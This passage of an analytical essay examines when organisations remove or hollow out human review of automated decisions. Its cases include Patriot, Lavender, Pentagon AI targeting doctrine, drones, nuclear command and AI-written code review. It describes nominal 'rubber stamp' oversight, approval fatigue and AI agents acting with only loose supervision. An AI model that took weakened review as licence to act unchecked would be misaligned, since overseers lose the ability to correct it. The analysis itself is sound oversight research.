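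The rule could easily have led to more deaths than it prevented. If it had spared the three airmen but let one missile through, it would have saved lives overall only if that missile killed fewer than three people, and the coalition was worried about chemical warheads. The Air Force could keep the rule against an enemy that fired nine missiles in a month, but it would probably have had to drop it against one that fired a hundred in a night.

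Even so, people can still make some of the decisions. Hawley accepts automatic fire against large missile attacks but considers it unsuitable against aircraft, which are slower and more often friendly. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control because it expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Choosing which building to bomb is usually less urgent than stopping a missile. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the army might kill. Early in the war, according to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber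 stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported the army's response that the system's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. The investigation relied on anonymous intelligence sources, and outsiders can't check its figures of 20 seconds per name and a 10% error rate. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made a human decision on paper. They differ on whether the officer did any real checking.

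If the 10% error rate is right, a list of 1,000 names includes about 100 people whom the system marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, an officer could get through the list in under six hours. Confirming that each target was male would catch very few of the mistakes, since most of the people wrongly marked would presumably be men too. Spending an hour on each name would take 25 officers one 40-hour week. An army at war can probably find 25 officers, so a staff shortage doesn't convincingly explain such short checks.

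Enemy speed doesn't explain them well either, because although some targets do move, the officers were often approving strikes on people's homes. A better explanation is that the army suffers little of the harm from a mistake. If an officer approves a strike on the wrong man, that man and perhaps his family die, while the army loses a bomb and possibly some foreign support. In the formula for the net cost of review, *s*, the organisation's share of the harm, is close to zero. If commanders also judge officers by the number of targets they produce, careful review makes an officer look unproductive. The incentives are then closer to those of the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS than to those of a Patriot crew, whose mistakes killed airmen on their own side.

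The army also lacks a good outcome measure, because after an air strike it may be impossible to tell whether the man it killed was a militant. It learns even less about people it decided not to bomb, which is the selective labels problem again. The army may therefore never find out whether its program is more accurate than its officers.

### American targeting in 2026

In April 2026, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg News saw the document, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document describes an expected change from the current practice, in which a human initiates an action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", roughly the difference between Patriot's two modes. It also suggests that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely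 autonomous systems.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This can be true of current systems even if the doctrine is written for different ones. The document is good evidence that American planners expect competitive pressure, but not that any army has yet lost a battle because its officers insisted on approving targets.

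The doctrine also expects AI to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that commanders then have less time to understand a machine's reasoning. An army can therefore keep its reviewers but reduce their review to a formality by speeding up the rest of the process.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell when this has happened. When Bloomberg reported on the doctrine, the Pentagon was investigating a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that had killed an estimated 120 children. The deaths were known quickly, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a person or a program proposed the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the human role in an attack is often unclear from public information.

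### Ukraine's drones and the broken radio link

The strongest pressure to take people out of targeting may come from radio jamming. In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by watching video sent by radio from the drone's camera. Both sides jam the signal, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone descends. On some newer drones, the pilot can mark a target on the screen, and software then follows it and steers the last part of the flight without a radio link. The pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

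If a hypothetical unit launches 100 drones at $500 each and jamming leaves it with 30 hits, each hit costs $1,667. Guidance software that adds $100 to each drone but raises the number of hits to 70 would cut the cost per hit to $857. The unit would see the benefit within days. The pressure to adopt the software would be much like the pressure in lending, with a clear measure, quick feedback and a rival that exploits any delay.

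But the benefit comes from getting through the jamming, and software is only one way to do that. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every attack. Still, competition has also led both armies to use a technology that keeps the human in control.

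Letting a drone search an area and choose its own target is a bigger step than letting software guide it over the last stretch. It could let one person launch many drones at once, which a cable can't do. Weapons with some autonomy have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but they differ in how much they do without a person, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Armies' use of last-stretch guidance software is therefore weak evidence that they have already handed over the choice of targets.

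### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It says that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US government treats "appropriate" as flexible. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

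Most of the directive concerns approval of the weapon itself. The military must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, and three senior officials must approve it before development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for an "urgent military need". Supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks are exempt from the review, as long as they target objects and not people. This exemption makes sense for the same reasons that Patriot has an automatic mode.

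The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover a program like Lavender, which gives officers a list of names. Such a program could still influence far more deaths than a single autonomous drone.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit operators' use of their own judgement.

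Congress could write the requirement into law, which a president couldn't change by memorandum. A Senate committee's defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they select targets. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that the House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. The office that would check the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

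American officials have said that the country may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about states. It can be self-fulfilling, because a rival that hears it has a reason to develop the weapons first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An AI company can also try to keep people in control through its contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed these safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

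Trump's June memorandum extended the policy to other suppliers. It told officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. Officials must also use contract terms to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which national security depends.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. A commander also can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during an operation. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no law clearly forbids fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon intends to keep a human in the loop anyway, a contract that says so would barely constrain it today. Its refusal to accept that term makes more sense if it wants to be free to change its mind, and the new targeting doctrine suggests that it does.

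The dispute involves ordinary commercial competition. A supplier that insists on human control can lose the contract to one that does not, even if no army is under pressure from an enemy. A requirement for human control therefore lasts only while the supplier offers something the buyer can't easily get elsewhere, or enough of its competitors insist on the same requirement.

### Why a person still decides on nuclear use

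Speed alone is not enough to remove human deciders, because nuclear command has kept them despite having very little time to respond to an attack. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After the warning has gone up the chain of command, a president may have only a few minutes to decide. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

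One reason is that a nuclear state doesn't have to fire first or quickly to retaliate. Submarines hidden at sea can survive an attack and respond hours or days later, whereas an interceptor is useless once the missile has landed. A country that waits may lose the missiles it keeps in silos, but with enough submarines it can still retaliate.

A mistaken launch would also be catastrophic for the country that made it, because its enemy could retaliate. That country would bear almost the full loss from its own mistake, unlike an army that bombs the wrong house. The loss is so large that even a very reliable machine isn't reliable enough. A warning system that raised a false alarm on only one day in 10,000 would still do so about once every 27 years. If it could launch missiles by itself, one false alarm might start a nuclear war.

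In one false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that several American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Another officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine, and one case can't show that people usually judge such warnings well. But nobody can train or test a machine on past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none.

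Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision to start a war. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rulers might prefer machines to officials because machines obey. But a machine that could start a war without the ruler's approval would take away the ruler's power, so it would appeal to rulers much less.

States have still automated some of the process. Hawley describes Safeguard, whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads, as nearly autonomous once someone had given permission to start. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate if its leaders were dead. By most accounts, the Soviets considered making the system fully automatic but left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate can therefore push a state toward automation, and that pressure could return if new sensors made submarines easier to find.

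The promises to keep a human in charge also cover only the last step. The Senate committee's bill would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that too. A president could keep the sole right to decide and still depend on AI to determine whether an attack is under way and which responses are available. With five minutes to choose, the president would find it hard to do much more than accept the AI's assessment.

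### Whether rivals can check a promise to keep humans

On 21 November 2026, the members of a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules would be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the treaty's members decide by consensus.

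The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before. That vote is a reasonable measure of world opinion, but the countries with the most to give up were not persuaded.

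Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or watch a factory, but they can't see from outside whether a person has to approve a shot. The Patriot missile system uses the same radar and launchers in its automatic and semi-automatic modes, and an operator changes between them with a switch. A software update could allow thousands of drones to fire without human approval overnight.

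Inspectors could ask to read the code, but a state would be reluctant to show a rival how its weapons recognise targets, and could install different code after the inspection. Records of each attack might show that someone pressed a button, but not whether that person had the time or information to decide, and the state could alter the records. They would be more useful to a country's own parliament or courts, which can question the people involved.

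Verification matters most when a state can gain by cheating. If Russia and Ukraine both promised to keep a pilot in control of each drone until impact, either could secretly break the promise and hit more targets the same week, so neither would have much reason to trust the other. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is easier to believe. If China secretly let a machine decide when to launch, the United States would be in greater danger, but it wouldn't become safer by doing the same.

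## Human review of code written by AI

A software company can learn whether a change to its code works much sooner than an army can learn whether an air strike killed the right man. Automated tests catch many errors within minutes. Software companies also face strong competition, and no law requires most of them to have people review code. Car lending was similar in these ways when software began to replace underwriters, so if the prediction drawn from finance is right, code review should be among the first kinds of human review to shrink.

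### What reviewers catch that tests miss

A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, which shows colleagues which lines the change adds and removes. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it. The developer can then merge the change, which makes it part of the program.

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. Suppose an online shop adds a page where customers can see their invoices. A test confirms that a customer can open her own invoice. A reviewer may notice that she can also open other people's by changing the number in the web address. Reviewers can also object to code that works but will be hard to change later. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists further purposes of review,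 such as spreading knowledge of the program and training new staff.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized company that sells software to businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happened, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

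The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it. The study's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some of the study's other methods gave smaller effects. Whatever the cause, somebody had to review the extra code or decide not to.

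The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. To read everything, each reviewer would have had to read roughly three and a half times as many lines as before.

They did not read everything, as the company's records show.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
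|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests after the increase, but a smaller share of the total. Of every 100 pull requests before the increase, about 39 drew a comment from a reviewer and 11 had no human review. For every 100 it had then, the company later had 310, of which about 65 drew a comment and 99 had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A developer can silently approve a change after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, but the records don't show how carefully anyone looked.

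He and his colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Delays across the company grew during 2025 and then shortened, mainly because fewer changes waited for a reviewer's comments rather than because people reviewed faster. Among merged changes that did get comments, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the increase. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

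### What happened to quality

The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. That share is a poor measure of quality because code merges more easily when nobody examines it closely. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, is a better measure, and it did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

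But the researchers also estimated that developers using AI at the level of April 2026 produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, and only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes corrected old errors or new ones introduced by the AI's code.

Together these results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They can't rule out a slow decline, because the study had no data on service failures, security flaws or how hard the code had become to maintain. They also don't show whether the company was right to rely less on reviewers, since it never compared similar changes with and without a human reviewer, as the car lender did with similar loans.

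It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from competitors. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held one up made a colleague's figures worse. The study doesn't show that the extra output won customers, or that rivals with more thorough review lost any. Unlike the car lender, which could see that its program earned more per loan, this company could see only that it was producing more code.

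### Whether review is the bottleneck

AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of finished software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, which are packaged versions of a program, rose by only 30%.

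Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks, including review. Their figures show where the gains disappear for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
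| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Most of the fall comes before a developer opens a pull request, and so before a colleague would normally review the code. With autocomplete, almost none of the gain remains by that point. With agents, the gain shrinks from 65% to 20% between the pull request and the release, and slow review could explain some of this. Developers also check the AI's code before opening a pull request, which may account for part of the earlier fall. But so may AI's tendency to write long-winded code, which would raise the number of lines without adding much to the program.

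The study did not measure the time people spent on review. Its economic model assumes that AI output is useless until a person has checked it, unless a stage is fully automated. Demirer and colleagues then chose the model's two main parameters to match the autocomplete results, which gives this formula for each stage:

g = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

*A* is how many times more work arrives from the stage before, and *g* is how many times more gets through if people put in no extra effort. Twice as much incoming work gives 1.43 times the output, ten times as much gives 1.59 times, and more than that adds almost nothing. If review is such a stage, a company that already has plenty of AI-written code gains almost nothing from more of it until it hires reviewers, automates their work or lets code skip them. The company in the study by He and colleagues did some of each. But the formula covers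 every kind of human effort, so it can't show that review in particular limits software output.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes an update every two weeks can put twice as many features into each one without releasing more often. Some companies may also be short of customers rather than reviewers. About 100,000 new apps a month reached Apple's App Store by April 2026, compared with between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. If nobody wants a company's app, dropping code review would save on wages but wouldn't attract users.

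### Public projects point both ways

Many projects on GitHub make their code public, often with a record of who reviewed it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents had written in popular projects. Most of the others had only AI agents as recorded reviewers. About 16% had a recorded human review, although people may have looked at more without leaving a comment.

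Human review may have become more common since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for code written by people. This is some evidence that developers can restore human review without a law requiring it. One possible reason is that maintainers of public projects often have no output target and have to deal with any problems in the code they accept.

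But the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. If that developer counts as the author rather than a reviewer, agents' code gets less independent review than human code. The researchers also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than people's pull requests did.

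AI reviewers do not yet seem able to fully replace people on these projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. In 60% of the rejected or abandoned AI-reviewed pull requests that the researchers examined, at most 30% of the AI's feedback was useful. The difference in merge rates is weaker evidence, because people may leave a pull request to an AI reviewer when they don't much care about it.

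### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Developers also review an agent's work while the agent is still running. Many agents ask permission before they delete a file or run a command. If a developer gets 100 of these requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, they will see a dangerous one about every two weeks. Approving every request would be the correct decision 99.9% of the time, so close attention rarely seems worthwhile.

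In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents, arguing that people who rely on agents lose, or never acquire, the skills needed to supervise them.

Their position paper argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment. Some of that research deals directly with programming. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. They also cite developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and more distant evidence such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence makes approval fatigue plausible, but it doesn't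 show how many errors fatigued developers let through or how quickly they lose their skills.

The records that He and colleagues studied only partly fit the argument. Silent approvals may have risen because reviewers were fatigued, or because they trusted the automated review that came first. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones, which one would not expect if they had stopped paying attention to AI's code.

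Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn how far to trust agents.

Their proposals would at least produce better evidence. A company could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch, which would help it tell whether they are really checking the work. It could also have developers regularly work without AI, and stop judging reviewers by how much code they let through. All of this would take time from producing code, so a company with a target like the one in He and colleagues' study has a reason not to do it.

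### A rule against human review

StrongDM, which makes security software, forbids human review of code on a small AI team it formed in July 2025. In February 2026 its chief technology officer published the team's rules, which include "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*) and a ban on people writing code. The chief technology officer also suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which is more than developers at the company in He and colleagues' study spent on their main AI tool in a month.

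Under these rules, people still describe what the software should do and the situations it must handle, and AI agents write and test code until it meets the description. At StrongDM, people also correct problems in the system as a whole. Willison (2026), an independent developer who had seen a demonstration, compares the arrangement to a "dark factory", which needs no lights because nobody works inside.

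This moves human judgement from the code to the description, which, like a test, covers only what someone thought to include. The flaw in the online shop's invoice page could survive if nobody had specified that customers must not see each other's invoices. StrongDM's account shows that a company can choose to work this way, but not that its software has fewer flaws than reviewed software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't ready for the question of who is responsible for such code.

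### Flaws that appear late

Software stops resembling finance when its errors take years to appear or harm someone else. Tests would not detect the invoice flaw, and nobody would revert the code until someone noticed the problem. The first person to notice might be a thief. Poor design can also go unnoticed at first, because the harm builds gradually as each later change takes longer to make.

He and colleagues' study ended in April 2026, too soon to show much of this. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for less than six months by then. Some of the car lender's bad loans also took more than a year to show up, but a lender knows when a loan is due to end, and there is no such date by which a security flaw must appear.

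Poor design mostly harms the company that wrote the code, although the manager who met a one-year target may have left before the harm appears. A security flaw can do most of its harm to customers. Suppose reviewers catch one serious flaw in every 2,000 changes, and each flaw would have caused $200,000 of damage. Review then prevents an average of $100 of damage per change. If it costs $30 in wages and $10 in delay, the company and its customers together are $60 better off per change. But if the company bears only a fifth of the damage, it spends $40 to save $20, a net cost of $20 before subtracting any liability that review avoids. Review pays for itself only if the company bears at least 40% of the damage.

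A software company doesn't profit directly from mistakes in its code, as a health insurer does when it wrongly refuses a claim, and it may lose customers after a serious breach. Until a breach happens, though, customers can compare products by features and price much more easily than by how carefully anyone read the code. A large business customer could require human review in its contract, but would then need a way to check that the reviewers were doing more than clicking "approve".

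## Which features of finance produce the pressure, and where else they are found

The table compares the cases on the features that seemed to matter in finance. The entries for exit and legitimacy are rough judgements, and "reportedly" marks accounts the organisation disputes.

| Case | Outcome measure | Feedback delay | Who bears errors | Exit | Source of pressure | Need for legitimacy | Human review |
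|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car-loan experiment | Profit per loan | 1–3 years | Lender | Easy | Rivals | Low | Removed for half of applications |
| Nissan and Volkswagen car loans | Defaults | 1–3 years | Lender | Easy | Rivals, weakly | Low | Kept for unclear cases |
| Zhejiang business lender | Profit per loan | Months to years | Lender | Possible | Rivals, interest-rate cap | Low | Removed, then restored |
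| Suppliers' credit limits | Late payment | Months | Supplier | Easy | Rivals | Low | Kept, with more discretion |
| NYSE trading floor | Spreads, pricing errors | Minutes to a day | Traders | Easy, except at the close | Rival exchanges | Low | Kept, but much smaller |
| European breast screening | Missed cancers | 2 years or more | Patients | Weak | Staff shortage | Medium | Second reader limited to exceptions, first kept |
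| US scan reading | Often none agreed | Years | Patients, partly hospitals | Weak | Staff shortage | Medium | Kept |
| US diabetic eye photographs | Missed disease | Years | Patients | Possible | Too few examinations | Medium | None, often where there was no examination before |
| Cigna's PxDx | Money saved | Savings at once, errors in months | Patients | Weak | Profit | High | Reportedly nominal |
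| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Money saved | Savings at once, errors in months | Patients | Weak | Profit, reported staff targets | High | Reportedly nominal |
| US bail | Missed court dates, for released defendants only | Months | Defendants, victims | None | Budget, weakly | High | Kept |
| AI arbitrator | Cost and speed | Cost at once, errors perhaps never | Losing party | Before opting in | Rival organisations | High, eased by consent | Kept |
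| Robodebt | Money recovered | Savings at once, errors in 2 years | Claimants | None | Budget | High | Removed |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Money recovered | Savings at once, errors in 2 years | Claimants | None | Budget | High | Removed, then restored |
| Albania's Diella | None for value choices | Years | Public | Elections only | Corruption | High | Kept by law |
| Patriot | Missiles and friendly aircraft hit | Seconds, but decades between wars | Own side and allies | None | Enemy | Low | Nominal, then restored |
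| Lavender | None reliable | Often never | People bombed | None | Enemy, perhaps target counts | High | Reportedly nominal |
| Ukraine's attack drones | Hits | Minutes to days | Unit, civilians | None | Enemy jamming | Medium | Kept for choosing the target |
| Nuclear launch | None | Too late to correct | Everyone | None | Enemy, weakly | High | Kept |
| Software company with an output target | Changes merged or undone | Minutes to years | Company, customers | Fairly easy | Managers' target | Low | None for 32% of changes |
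| StrongDM's AI team | Tests passed | Minutes to years | Company, customers | Fairly easy | Managers' choice | Low | Removed |

### A measurable cost is enough

Organisations do not need proof that a machine decides better before they remove human reviewers. The car lender had a good measure of decision quality, but the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS removed their reviewers without one. They could see only how much money they were saving. Reviewers are probably more likely to be removed where an organisation can measure their wages but not the mistakes they catch than where it can measure neither.

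Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a simple model of this, though no data. In their model, work moves toward whichever decider has the highest score:

score = quality ÷ cost + fit with existing systems

Suppose an officer gets 95% of cases right at $50 a case, and a program gets 80% right at $1 a case. Ignoring fit, the officer scores 0.019 and the program 0.80. Even if the program got 90% of cases wrong, it would score five times as high as the officer, because the formula also leaves out the cost of errors. That omission would be absurd for a car lender, which loses money on every bad loan, but it fairly describes a benefits agency that doesn't pay for its mistakes.

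A measure of quality matters more for bringing people back. The Zhejiang lender could see how much business it was losing and hired loan officers again within two years, whereas Robodebt continued for four years until a court case. Even precise measures don't always show whether removing people made things worse. Brogaard and colleagues found that closing the NYSE floor made trading worse, while Hu and Murphy found that it improved the closing auction.

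### Weak exit protects whoever decides

Defendants, benefit claimants and women invited for breast screening can't easily go elsewhere. Courts kept their judges and screening programmes kept at least one radiologist, but the two benefits agencies removed their officers. When people can't easily leave, an organisation can keep reviewers whom competition would have forced it to drop, but it can also drop reviewers whom those people would have wanted to keep.

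The best way to separate these cases is by who bears the harm from mistakes. The two insurers and the two benefits agencies gained money from wrongful refusals or false debts, and in all four cases human review disappeared or reportedly became nominal. A bail court gains nothing by jailing the wrong person, and a country that launched nuclear missiles by mistake might be destroyed.

The Patriot missile system shows the limits of this explanation. Its crews did little real review, even though its errors killed airmen on their own side. After long years without combat, the Army had little experience of the harm poor review could do. Suffering the harm from errors protects review only if the errors are frequent enough to notice or frightening enough that people prepare for them.

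Customers' ability to go elsewhere can also protect human review when they can see what they are choosing. Two construction companies can refuse to use the AI arbitrator, but someone buying health insurance can't see how many minutes the insurer's doctors spend on a claim before denying it.

### Budgets, staff shortages and targets can replace rivals

Robodebt shows that budget pressure can remove human review even without competition. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that AI tools can deliver the automation they promise only to the extent that people check them less. Suppose a police officer needs four hours to read a case file and ten minutes to read an AI summary of it. A manager may expect to save almost four hours, but the officer has to read the file to be sure that the summary includes everything important. A budget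 that assumes the full saving therefore leaves no time for the officer to check the summary against the file.

The conflict is weaker for narrow tools, such as a bail score, because the judge can weigh one number against everything else in the case. A general-purpose system, by contrast, does the analysis the reviewer would have used to check it. But *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* overstates the problem, because checking can take much less time than doing the work. Officers could read the full file for a random tenth of cases, or the system's summary could link each claim to its source page. Managers would still have to spend some of the expected savings on this checking.

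*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) claims more broadly that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Bail is a counterexample so far, because a county can cut its jail costs without removing the judge. Budgets threaten review mainly when the reviewers are themselves a large expense or stop the organisation from collecting money.

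Staff shortages usually lead organisations to spread reviewers more thinly rather than remove them. Review can then become nominal without anyone deciding that it should. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI had increased the burden of review, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up.

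Managers can also create pressure that has little to do with rivals. He and colleagues cite the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Its engineers had a strong reason to use AI, whether or not Coinbase was losing customers.

### Legitimacy protects what people can see

The need for legitimacy is more likely to keep a person involved than to make that person consider the decision carefully. Experiments on AI in court found that decisions seemed fairer when a human reviewed them, even briefly. Albania's Constitutional Court requires an accountable official but can't ensure that the official studies the bids.

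Bail judges still depart from their risk scores. One likely reason is that they decide in front of the defendant and often the defendant's lawyer, who would notice if the judge ignored them. But a patient who receives a letter signed by an insurer's doctor can't tell how long the doctor spent on the case. The need for legitimacy would protect the review itself, as well as the signature, if organisations had to publish how long their reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

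### Why the differences may fade

Outcomes that nobody measures today may become measurable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that automation once depended on whether work was routine and now depends on whether anyone can measure it. AI makes more work measurable by turning previously unrecorded things into data. Experts add to that data when they write down what they know, as the Zhejiang loan officers do in their comments, and so help train their replacements. A screening programme could also link every mammogram to later diagnoses at any hospital and use its ordinary records to compare human and machine readers.

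But even complete records cannot show directly what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or which sentence would be just. Better measurement could also favour human reviewers. If insurers had to publish what happened to the patients they refused, they would have more reason to review refusals carefully.

People may also get used to decisions without a human. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all the practitioners described human approval as today's default. Many expected people to move to a supervisory role, and one, discussing the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The interviews are good evidence of what professionals plan, but not of what the public will accept.

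Software developers' behaviour suggests that such habits spread unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people probably explain it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for the contributors who seem to automate the most, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Their code already got less review than other people's before they used AI agents, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference.

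Pressure could also pass from one part of society to another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may protect themselves in one area by becoming more vulnerable in another. If AI did most paid work and governments taxed its profits to support everyone else, people would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because governments can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. If voters lost influence in this way, they would find it harder to insist on human review in courts or benefits agencies. No country is close to this situation yet, so this part of the argument is speculative.

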